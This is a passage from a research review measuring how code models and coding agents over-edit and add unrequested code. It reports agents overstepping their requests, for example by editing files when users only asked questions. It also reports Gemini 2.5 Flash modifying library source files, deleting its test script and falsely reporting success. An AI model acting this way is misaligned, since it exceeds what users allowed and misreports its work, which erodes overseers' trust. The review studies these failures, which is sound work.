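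Unnecessary features reappear in *RealBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating code at the scale of a whole repository. It groups them with missing functions under "requirement errors", so a total for that category would count both problems together.

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, object to relying on benchmarks at all. They accept that CoderEval's tasks are more realistic than HumanEval's, but point out that a docstring may not resemble what developers ask a model to do. They started from 20 interviews, 299 conversations with ChatGPT and 914 GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) whose messages seemed to describe a problem caused by a model. After removing false matches, they identified 87 types of issue, 50 of which were not in earlier classifications.

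This approach can find problems that no benchmark test would detect, such as an extra feature that a developer noticed and removed. It cannot measure how often models add unrequested features, because it starts from complaints and does not count the generated code that nobody complained about. The commits had to mention an AI tool, and the conversations had to contain an apology or a similar admission from ChatGPT. If a model added a sort and the developer never traced the resulting bug to it, neither collection would include the case.

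## How much do models add when they repair a single function?

In the most detailed measurement so far, five leading models repaired small faults in short Python functions. Nearly half of the repairs that passed the tests also included changes that weren't needed to fix the fault, such as adding input checks, rewriting working steps or changing the output format. The 12% figure from 2024 doesn't count such repairs because it covers only code that failed.

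Measuring additions in code that passes its tests requires knowing how small a correct repair could have been. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) therefore created the faults themselves. They used 400 exercises from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems with descriptions, correct solutions and tests. They automatically changed one or two details in each solution, for example by replacing `<` with `<=`, shifting a list index by one or reversing a sort. They kept a faulty version only if it failed the tests, so undoing the change is the smallest repair, or very nearly.

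The functions average about 10 lines of code. Half of the repairs need only one token edit (a token is a name, number, operator or bracket), and none affects more than two lines. The prompt contains the problem description and the faulty function, and ends with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The word "complete" is a poor choice because a model could take it as an invitation to add things.

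### Excess edit distance

Call the faulty function C, the correct one G and the model's version M. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess edit distance is then:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the correct function body is `return names[0]` and the faulty one is `return names[1]`. Each has five tokens and they differ in one, so d(G, C) is 1/5, or 0.2. A model corrects the index but also adds a sort, giving `return sorted(names)[0]`, which has eight tokens. Turning the faulty version into this takes one replacement and three insertions (`sorted` and two parentheses), so d(M, C) is 4/8, or 0.5. The excess is 0.3. If the tests only use lists already in alphabetical order, this repair passes.

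The same sort in a function of the benchmark's average length, 110 tokens, would give an excess of only about 0.03. The measure depends on how much code changed, regardless of how much harm the change could do. For example, renaming a variable on every line gives a high excess but affects no caller. The measure captures over-editing, which means changing more existing code than a task requires, and unrequested additions are only one form of over-editing.

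Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity, which is the cognitive complexity of the model's repair minus that of the correct solution. Cognitive complexity counts branches and loops, with extra weight for nested ones.

To check the measures, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without seeing the scores or the models' names. Where there was a clear majority, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Their judgments matched the added complexity scores less often, in 72.7% of pairs for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness.

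In a separate audit, one annotator read 100 passing repairs with a high excess. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide about the other 4. A high excess therefore usually means over-editing, which the annotator found in 82.3% of the 96 decided cases.

### Sixty new lines for a one-line bug

One of the tasks contains an off-by-one error, and changing a single line is enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, deleted 5 lines and inserted 60. The new code validates the inputs, converts number types, skips missing values and resamples a curve (computes new points along it). The tests require none of this, although the specification includes more than the tests.

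Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task alone can't explain why GPT-5.4 added so much.

The full comparison covers 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with an average excess of 0.195. These are some of the results for models with little or no reasoning before the answer:

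| Model (maker) | Passed the tests | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 91.8% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 87.8% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 86.0% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.0% | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 77.5% | 0.28 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80.8% | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 77.0% | 0.33 | 1.56 |
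| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 73.8% | 0.40 | 2.88 |

GPT-5.5's excess is more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. If a model only inserts code, an excess of 0.30 in a function of average length means about 50 extra tokens, which makes the function nearly 50% longer. An excess of 0.07 means about 9 extra tokens.

Zhu and colleagues stress that a good pass rate can hide large edits, as it does for GPT-5.5. But in their results, the models that repaired the most functions strongly tended to change the least code. The ten settings with the highest pass rates all have an excess below 0.12, and the ten with the lowest are all above 0.22. The surplus changes may break some repairs, or better models may locate the fault more exactly, but the pass rates and averages aren't enough to tell which.

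Reasoning before answering slightly reduced the excess for most models in a matched comparison, but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's average added complexity rose from 0.79 to 1.02 with reasoning.

Larger models did not reliably over-edit less, either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion version to 0.127 in the 32-billion version. One small increase is weak evidence that larger models add more, but it counts against the idea that over-editing disappears as models grow.

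### What the models added

To find out what the surplus code does, Zhu and colleagues made five faulty versions of each exercise, 2,000 in all, and had five models repair every one. Of the 10,000 repairs, 8,195 passed the tests, and 530 of those had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 read the changes and gave each repair whichever of five labels applied.

| Kind of change | Share of the 530 heavily over-edited repairs | Share of all passing repairs (approximate) |
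|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | 25% |
| Rewritten data flow (solving the task again instead of patching the code) | 63.2% | 14% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | 19% |
| Added features, such as extra plotting or reporting | 23.6% | 12% |
| Backup resources or built-in data | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The last column combines the shares that Zhu and colleagues publish for repairs with different amounts of excess. By the same calculation, about 47% of all passing repairs received at least one label.

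Of the passing repairs, 19% were labelled as changing what the function returns, writes or modifies. This is a rough estimate, partly because the label for changed outputs is the least reliable of the five. When five models labelled the same 500 repairs independently, their agreement on this label was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 for the other labels. The labels also come from reading the changes, not from running the old and new functions on the same inputs.

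GPT-5.5 labelled repairs from five models, including itself, and had produced 213 of the 530 heavily over-edited ones. About 81% of those 213 contain defensive checks, compared with 53% of the other models' repairs. Without GPT-5.5's repairs, rewritten data flow becomes the most common kind of change, at 69.7%. The ranking in the table therefore depends a good deal on which models are in the sample.

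One of GPT-5.5's repairs shows how an unrequested change could break other code. The function measures processor usage and writes each measurement to a file as a JSON record on its own line. The faults were in a check on the timing settings, the timing of the loop and the choice of which line of system output to read. GPT-5.5 fixed them, but it also made the function collect the measurements in memory and write them as one JSON array. The repair passed the tests, but a program that expects one record per line would no longer work.

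Another function counts how often words occur, leaving out stopwords (very common words such as "the"). The repair only had to correct the counting and remove a sort argument that had no effect. GPT-5.5 also added a built-in list of stopwords for cases where the usual list is unavailable. The original would presumably have stopped with an error then, but the new version returns counts based on a different list, and the caller cannot tell.

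Other additions are easier to spot. DeepSeek V3.2 had to correct a sample size and an index in a plotting function, but it also added scatter points, a theoretical curve, lines for the mean and standard deviation, a legend and a grid.

### Which faults led to the largest edits

Faults in slice bounds, where the code takes the wrong part of a list, led to the highest excess, at 0.353. Models repaired 87.4% of these faults, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the excess. Wrong list indexes came next at 0.244, followed by inverted sort orders at 0.239 and wrong comparisons at 0.210.

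Zhu and colleagues suggest that such faults are ambiguous, because a wrong index can look like a missing safety check. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Functions that contain slices may also differ from the rest. If they are shorter, for instance, the same added check would produce a higher excess.

Only 9 of the 400 main tasks have an inverted sort order and only 3 have faulty slice bounds, far too few for a comparison, so the analysis of faults uses the enlarged set of 2,000. The additional examples still come from the same 400 exercises, and some of the faulty versions are duplicates. Leaving out the duplicates reduces the number of heavily over-edited repairs from 530 to 318. The ranking of slices and sorts may therefore depend on only a few distinct functions.

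### How many of the changed lines were needed?

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures over-editing in lines of code. Its main set contains 5,751 Python programs, each with one to four one-line bugs. Language models wrote the bugs, and the benchmark's developers kept only those that made the tests fail.

For each bug, the scoring software takes the lines the model changed at that location, puts them into a copy of the program with every other bug fixed, and runs the tests. If the tests pass, it searches for the smallest block of those lines that still passes. Edit precision is the total number of lines in these smallest blocks divided by the total number of lines the model changed. If a model rewrites five lines to fix a one-line bug when one would have been enough, its precision is 20%. Up to two extra lines also count as needed if the fix depends on them.

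OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs with a precision of 39.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed on 79.0% with a precision of 45.0%. So more than half of the lines these two models changed did not contribute to a working fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often, on 75.7% of the programs, but its precision was 71.8%.

All of these models had instructions to make minimal edits. Without that instruction, on a sample of 500 programs, GPT-5.1-Codex stayed below 20%, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed below 60%.

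In another respect, the main figures understate the models' precision, because the developers removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine tested models had repaired perfectly. Including those programs raises precision to 50.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 56.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

The kind of bug also matters. In an early pilot with simple faults such as swapped operators, leading models reached at least 90% on both pass rate and precision. Zhu and colleagues used similarly simple faults and still found a lot of over-editing. Their prompt probably explains much of the difference, since it asked the model to "complete" the function.

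The developers also inspected 240 repairs by hand. Of the repairs that passed and fixed every bug but had imperfect precision, 66.8% altered correct code, 7.8% were complete rewrites and only 9.8% added redundant checks. Defensive checks were far more common in the 530 repairs by the other team's models, but those repairs were extreme cases, and the prompt did not ask for small edits.

Over-editing made some repairs fail. Of the failed repairs with some correct edits, 39.2% fixed all the original bugs but introduced a new one, and would have passed if the model had left the rest of the program alone.

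Repairs that passed were much safer, at least on competition problems. The developers took 216 passing repairs that differed from the reference solution and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own hidden tests, which rejected only 4. But a competition problem specifies the output closely, and no other code calls the solution, so these programs have little undocumented behavior that a repair could break.

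### Newer models

Newer models are more precise but still change too much. The benchmark has a second set of 484 programs with longer bugs, nearly half of them in files from real projects. Precision on this set was 37.1% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 60.9% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 77.8%.

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, tested later models on 1,205 programs from the main set, again with a request for minimal edits. They also gave the models 1,512 correct programs with the same prompt, which claims that the code contains errors. (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are more recent still, but *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measures them on whole repositories.)

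| Model | Buggy programs: passed | Edit precision | Lines changed | Correct programs: left unchanged | Correct programs: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 61.5% | 4.1 | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.0% | 53.5% | 5.2 | 31.0% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.1% | 57.8% | 4.8 | 39.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 75.3% | 55.3% | 5.2 | 22.1% | 17.9% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the four, edited more than half of the correct programs and broke almost one in ten. The prompt wrongly called the programs faulty, so some of this editing is understandable, and the figures don't show what a model would do with correct code without that claim. But people do report bugs that don't exist, and a model that acts on such a report can break a working function.

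## How much do coding agents add when they change a whole repository?

Coding agents change more than twice as many lines as the developers who did the same tasks, but most of the extra lines are tests and documentation. About a quarter of the separate blocks of program code that agents write make no difference to the test results. By the same check, developers' patches contain at least as much unneeded code.

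These results come from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, in which Goel, Steenhoek and Hu of Microsoft analysed 7,660 runs by 18 models. Every run solved its task, whereas the 2024 study covered only failures. Of these runs, 6,728 are from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects. The other 932 are from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks that require new features and span five programming languages. All the runs used GitHub's Copilot CLI as their harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and permissions.

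### Undoing a patch block by block

Studies of single functions can compare a repair with a known minimal one. Nobody knows the smallest correct patch for an issue in a real project, so Goel and colleagues take the agent's own patch apart:

1. They replay the run by applying the agent's edits to the original files in order, noting which step last wrote each line. If the result differs from the submitted patch, they drop the run. On SWE-bench Verified, 96.7% of the solved runs replayed exactly.
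2. They split the patch into blocks. A block is a group of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as a single block. Each block is code, tests, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting.
3. They trace each block to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines. GPT-6.1 Sol, with the help of two fixed rules, labels the purpose of that step, such as debugging or fixing.
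4. They undo one block and leave the rest of the patch in place.
5. They rerun the task tests, which are the tests the benchmark uses to decide whether a task is solved. If the tests now fail, the block was needed.

The necessity precision of a patch is the share of its blocks that were needed:

necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

The paper illustrates this with an invented bug. The call `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`, and an agent submits a patch with four blocks:

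| Block | Purpose of the step that wrote it | Tests after undoing it | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check on the input's type | Debugging | Pass | No |
| A debug message in the log | Debugging | Pass | No |
| The fix for empty text | Fixing | Fail | Yes |
| A new name for a local variable | Revising the fix | Pass | No |

One block of four was needed, so the necessity precision is 1/4.

The study's main measure is code necessity, which is the same share among code blocks only. The benchmark restores its own test files before running the tests, so undoing an agent's test edits could never change the test results.

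The method misses any addition that shares a block with needed code. If the agent had fixed a bug and sorted the result on the same line, the whole line would count as needed. The method also misses part of an addition that spans several blocks. Suppose an agent adds an unrequested report, with a new function in one block and the call to it in another. Undoing only the function makes the program crash at the call, so the function counts as needed. The opposite error happens when two blocks each fix the bug independently. Undoing either one leaves the bug fixed, so both count as unneeded.

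### Most of the extra lines are tests

The median model's patches for SWE-bench Verified change 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' patches. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it includes the agents' tests but not the developers', which the benchmark keeps in a separate patch. Outside test files, the ratio is 1.09. For code blocks alone, it is 0.86, so the median model writes less code than the developers did.

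Agents edited a test file in 81.5% of their patches. Goel and colleagues' method can't grade test edits, so they group all of them with the unneeded blocks as "extra edits". Tests make up 61% of these extra edits, code 21% and documentation 13%. Many of the tests are probably welcome, since in a separate experiment they caught most of the artificial bugs put into the code.

The mix is different in DeepSWE, where 58% of the extra edits are code and 26% are tests. Its patches have about six times as many blocks, so there is more code that could be unneeded.

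On SWE-bench Verified, mean code necessity is 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. On that benchmark, 11 of the 18 models leave significantly less unneeded code than developers, 4 show no clear difference, and 3 leave more. On DeepSWE, the mean is 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

### Is it 11% or 26%?

A mean code necessity of 0.887 means that, on average, 11% of a patch's code blocks are unneeded. The unneeded share of all the code blocks agents write is much higher, at about 26% (3,753 of 14,591).

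The difference arises because the mean gives every patch the same weight, whatever its size. Suppose one patch has a single block, which is needed, and another has nine blocks, three of them unneeded. The unneeded shares are 0% and 33%, which average 17%. But across both patches, 3 of the 10 blocks are unneeded, or 30%.

A patch with only one code block also gets a perfect score automatically, because undoing that block brings the original problem back. Half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's have only one block. Among patches with at least two, agents average about 0.75 and developers 0.73.

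The 26% figure is therefore more useful to someone reviewing a patch of any size. The equivalent figure for developers is 33% (434 of 1,317 blocks), so agents don't look worse than people on this measure.

### What the unneeded blocks do

A block that the tests don't need can still change what the program does. To find out how often this happens, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran each script on three versions of the project: the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they checked, 89% changed behaviour. Typically, the block raised or suppressed an error for inputs similar to those in the issue.

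It would be wrong to conclude that 89% of the unneeded blocks are unrequested features, because the developer's patch often behaves in the same way:

| Result of the scripts | Share of unneeded code blocks |
|---|---|
| The developer's patch behaves like the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| The developer's patch behaves like the agent's patch without the block | 44.6% |
| The developer's patch matches neither version, or the results are mixed | 8.5% |
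| The block changes nothing that the scripts detect | 11.5% |

In the first group, the agent and the developer made the same change but the tests didn't check it, so these blocks were probably part of the task. The second group, which Goel and colleagues call unrequested changes, contains 1,586 blocks, or roughly one for every four solved tasks.

The label "unrequested" is a little too strong, because the scripts compare the agent's code with the developer's, not with the request. They would class Codex's acceptance of the address `::1` in the 2024 study as unrequested, although the docstring covered it. The count also depends on which model writes the scripts. On a sample of 388 blocks, Claude Opus 5.5's scripts found a change in behaviour in 81%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's found one in 89%.

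### A stricter check reverses the comparison with developers

The same scripts allow a stricter definition of unneeded code, under which a block is needed if undoing it makes the tests fail or if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. The 35.5% of agents' unneeded blocks in the first group then count as needed. So do far more of the developers' blocks, and the developers' lead over the agents becomes 4.5 percentage points. The researchers also tried a lenient definition, in which any change in behaviour makes a block needed.

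| A block is needed if undoing it... | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails the task tests | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| fails the tests or removes behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| fails the tests or changes any behaviour | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The strict check favours developers by design. It compares each patch's behaviour with that of the developer's patch, so it counts everything the developer added as needed, including anything nobody asked for. It counts an agent's additions as needed only if the developer made them too. The lenient check has the opposite flaw, because it would count every unrequested sort as needed.

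None of the three is a fair comparison, so it is still unknown whether agents or developers add more. To settle this, people who know the project would have to judge each block without knowing who wrote it. The researchers have prepared 80 blocks for this but have not yet collected the judgments.

### Debugging leftovers are rare

Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified while writing their intended fix, and another 11% while revising it. Only 154 blocks, in 55 patches, were left over from debugging, such as a print statement that the agent forgot to delete. Agents almost always remove their temporary scripts and messages before they submit a patch.

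Goel and colleagues had expected debugging to produce more of the unneeded blocks. Before the main experiments, they decided to count it as a dominant source if its share was at least 40%. The share is 25.7% with tests included, but nearly all of those blocks are regression tests that agents wrote before the fix and kept. Excluding tests, it is 3.9%. The researchers departed from their plan by excluding tests after a pilot showed that most extra edits were tests. The change was sensible, since a test that an agent keeps on purpose is not left over from debugging.

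The additions are mostly part of what the agent treats as its solution. They are slightly less common in the first version of a fix, where 25% of blocks are unneeded, than in revisions, where 29% are.

### Differences between models

The model makes a considerable difference. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solve almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini leaves 1.23 unneeded code blocks per solved task and Sonnet 0.34. The table shows ten of the 18 models:

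| Model | SWE-bench Verified: solved | Code necessity | DeepSWE: solved | Code necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.4% | 0.897 | 66.4% | 0.822 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 0.924 | 58.4% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | 65.5% | 0.748 |
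| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.4% | 0.887 | 68.1% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 21.2% | 0.798 |
| Developers | | 0.864 | | 0.785 |

The three models that leave significantly more unneeded code than developers on SWE-bench Verified are all versions of Gemini Flash. Newer versions of a model are not reliably better. Code necessity fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol and from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, but Claude Haiku's rose from 0.873 in version 4.5 to 0.913 in version 5.5.

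When Zhu and colleagues tested models on repairing single functions, the models that solved the most tasks also changed the least. This pattern does not hold when models change whole repositories. On SWE-bench Verified, solve rate and code necessity are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.10). On DeepSWE, the rank correlation is −0.59, so models that solve more tasks tend to leave more unneeded code. The correlation is still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model solved, so it is not explained only by stronger models solving harder tasks.

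One possible explanation is that stronger models build more of each feature than the tests check. The researchers ran no behaviour scripts on DeepSWE, so useful but untested code counts as unneeded there. This effect can be large. On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, passing the tests requires only about half of the developers' own code blocks. The correlation is also based on only 17 models, many of them from the same families. It is good evidence that better models do not automatically add less, though it is weak evidence that they add more unwanted features.

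Changing the harness had little effect. When some of the same models ran in Claude Code or Codex CLI, average code necessity changed by less than 0.02 in either direction.

### Why another study found longer patches

Other studies of coding agents from 2026 report rates from 6% to 76%. These are shares of different things, such as patches, runs or complaints, so none can be compared directly with the 11% or the 26%.

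Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured the length in characters of models' patches that solved SWE-bench Verified tasks. Even after they removed tests, new files and everything that was not Python, the models' patches were longer on average than the developers', and the ratio of model to developer length was higher for newer models. For every model, more than 15% of the patches were over one and a half times as long as the developer's.

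This is compatible with the ratio of 0.86 because the two calculations treat small fixes differently. Suppose a developer changes 2 lines for one task and 40 for another, and an agent changes 8 and 30. The agent changes fewer lines in total (38 compared with 42), but its patches are 4 times and 0.75 times as long as the developer's, an average of about 2.4. Wang and colleagues average the ratios, so a few short fixes that the agent lengthens can push the average above 1 even when it changes fewer lines overall. They also count comments, which the figure of 0.86 leaves out.

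To find out why patches were longer, they showed those that exceeded the developer's length to two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models could choose several reasons for each patch:

| Reason for the extra length | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|
| Wordier code for the same fix | About 60% |
| Changes beyond the request | 50–65% |
| Defensive checks | 20–30% |
| Extra comments and documentation | 20–30% |
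| Unnecessary structure, such as new classes | About 10% |

The two models were told that the developer's patch was minimal and optimal, and they had to give at least one reason for every patch. "Changes beyond the request" also included reformatting and any edit to a file that the developer had not changed. The 50–65% figure therefore probably overstates how many of these patches contain unrequested features.

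The two models also labelled differences in behaviour in all the solved patches, whatever their length, which is closer to the question. They labelled unrelated changes in behaviour in more than 10% of patches and missing functionality in around 20%. So agents left out something the developer had included more often than they added something unrelated.

### Changes to code that should have stayed the same

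*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59.33% of cases. This figure measures something different from the problem in solved patches, so it does not show that the problem is much worse.

On tasks where the agent had to write a function's missing code, the researchers compared only the docstrings (the functions' written descriptions), because the new code was bound to differ from the original. GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness altered the docstring in 59.33% of these runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code did so in only 2.17% of runs on the same kind of task. Altering a docstring is an unrequested edit, but it normally doesn't change what the function returns.

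In another set of tasks, agents had to move a function to a different file and update the code that depended on it. Do and colleagues compared the whole function, including its code, and found that GPT-5 in OpenHands had changed it in 76% of runs. This is better evidence of over-editing, although the figure still includes docstring edits, and a few functions may have needed a small change to work in their new file. Each kind of move had only 50 test cases per agent.

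Changes to a function's signature were rare, but one shows how an agent can break a caller. GPT-5, running in the harness Agno, had to write the body of `fib(cv=1, lv=0)`, which adds its two inputs. It also changed both default values to `None` and made the function return 1 when `cv` is missing, so `fib(lv=5)` now gives 1 instead of 6.

Agents sometimes edited other files as well. When asked only to test a function in the library boto, Gemini 2.5 Flash modified two of the library's source files to get around compatibility problems. It then deleted its own test script and reported that the test had succeeded. All the models in this benchmark date from 2025, so the benchmark's rates may not apply to current models.

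### Edits in response to a question

An agent can also add code when the user has not asked for any change. Lim and Neo (2026) tested this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut off 100 recorded sessions between developers and Claude Code partway through, then had the model under test continue each one as the agent. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, played the user and made up the results of the agent's commands.

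In one scenario, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 nevertheless created, edited or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting the run fail. Kimi K3 treated this as a request for a fix, edited three files and included a change the user had never mentioned.

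These counts include edits to comments and text documents, so the rates for changes to program code must be lower. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three, all because the edits did not affect how the program worked. The scenario also gave the models repeated opportunities to overstep, so 31% is not an estimate of how often Kimi K3 oversteps in ordinary use. Across the study's three scenarios, about seven in ten sessions received the lowest possible score for overeagerness.

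The same behaviour occurs in real work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. It found 16,118 and classed 10.20% of them as "self-initiated overreach", meaning the agent went beyond the request. In some of these, the agent took a question as permission to change code. In others, it expanded a narrow task by adding infrastructure or changing the program's architecture.

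The 10.20% is a share of complaints, not sessions. That is about 1,640 episodes, or 8 per 100 sessions, and one session can contain several. Some unrequested additions are in other categories. For example, one developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues count this as breaking an explicit constraint, a category that covers 38.33% of the episodes.

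Complaints of all kinds became less frequent per developer message, and a falling share of complaints were about overreach. This suggests that obvious overreach is declining. But complaint counts exclude unwanted features that developers delete without comment and changes they never notice, such as a list that now comes back sorted.

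## Why do models add what nobody asked for?

There are three main explanations for unrequested additions. A model may imitate the code it was trained on, where the added step often comes after similar lines. It may write as if every request asked for more robust code. Or the request may leave a point open, so the model has to decide it. Experiments with current coding agents best fit the second explanation, but none isolates the cause of an added sorting step.

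### Imitation

A language model writes code one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a large collection of text and code.

Suppose Codex has reached the last line of `parser_flags` and has written `return " ".join(`. The probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

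| Next token | Probability | Resulting line |
|---|---|---|
| `flags` | 0.60 | `return " ".join(flags)` |
| `sorted` | 0.30 | `return " ".join(sorted(flags))` |
| Anything else | 0.10 | Various |

If the model writes ten versions of the function, about three will sort the flags. The docstring affects this probability, as does every other line of the text so far. A docstring that specified the parser's own order might lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.05, and one version in twenty would still sort them.

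Small differences in the training code can have a large effect, because some tools always take the most probable token instead of picking one at random. With the numbers in the table, such a tool would never add the sort, but it would add it every time if the training code had made `sorted` slightly more probable than `flags`.

Sorting before joining may be common in Python code because programmers often join the items of a set, which has no dependable order, and sorting them first makes the text come out the same every time. A model trained on such code could also sort lists, whose order may matter. This could plausibly explain `parser_flags`, but nobody has checked it against Codex's training data, which OpenAI did not publish.

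If imitation is the cause, models should most often add the steps that are most common in their training code. They should also add unrequested steps without post-training, the later stage in which some answers are rewarded over others based on ratings, tests or other scores. CodeGen learned only by predicting the next token, and Tambon and colleagues still gave its failed functions 13 NPC labels. So post-training isn't necessary for unrequested additions, although it could make them more common.

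The clearest evidence that models reproduce familiar patterns even when those patterns are wrong comes from *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* by Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023). They took 16,899 bugs from Java projects that developers had each fixed by changing a single statement. They gave Codex the code before each bug and compared its continuation with the bug and the fix. The larger of two Codex models reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times, and wrote something else in the rest. On average, it assigned about the same probability to its code whether that code matched a bug or a fix.

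Every test location was a place where a person had already made the mistake, and the preceding code may make that mistake likely for anyone, so this result doesn't mean that Codex wrote two bugs for every correct statement. Codex also wasn't simply copying the projects' latest files, because developers had fixed all of the bugs by February 2019 and OpenAI collected the training data in 2020 or later, though the data could have included older copies. Most importantly here, the bugs are wrong statements of many kinds, and few resemble an added sorting step.

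Jesse and colleagues also placed an automatically written comment above the line that Codex had to write. When the comment described the correct line, which gave away part of the answer, Codex produced 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes, a ratio of about 1.0, compared with 2.0 without a comment. When the comment described the buggy line instead, the ratio was about 1.6. So even a misleading comment brought a little under half of the improvement. This part is consistent with imitation, since commented code in the training data may be more careful. The rest seems to come from the information about the correct line.

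### A sort without its key

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a more relevant mistake in prompts by beginners. It studied 1,749 prompts that 80 students had written for a later Codex model. Two of the tasks required the function to return one item from each record, with the results sorted by a different item in the record.

Suppose the task is to return physicists' names by year of birth, and the input is `[["Curie", 1867], ["Bohr", 1885]]`. The correct result is Curie, Bohr. The model's code kept only the names and then called `sort`, which would return them alphabetically here, as Bohr, Curie.

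Lucchetti and colleagues suggest that programmers rarely discard the sorting key before they sort, so the training code may contain few examples of what to do next. They offer this only as a plausible explanation and did not examine the training data. The students had asked for a sort, and the model carried out that step badly by using a plain `sort` where it made no sense. The case therefore doesn't show that models add sorts unprompted.

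Another task in the collection was to capitalise every other letter of a text. For three students, the model's code took every second letter, capitalised those, and attached the others at the end, so "kitten" became "KTEitn" instead of "KiTtEn". Nobody had asked for the letters to be reordered. Taking every second item is a standard piece of Python, so imitation may have played a part, but the model may also have just made a mistake.

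### Editing another model's code

If training gives each model its own habits, a model should make more changes when it edits code that follows different habits. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on functions from projects written in Rust. Five models each wrote their own versions of existing functions, and then every model made the same requested change to every version, including its own.

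The researchers counted how many characters each edit changed, leaving out comments and formatting. On each task, they gave the smallest of the five edits a score of 0 and the largest a score of 1. These are the averages:

| Model making the edit | Editing its own code | Editing the other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.39 |
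| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

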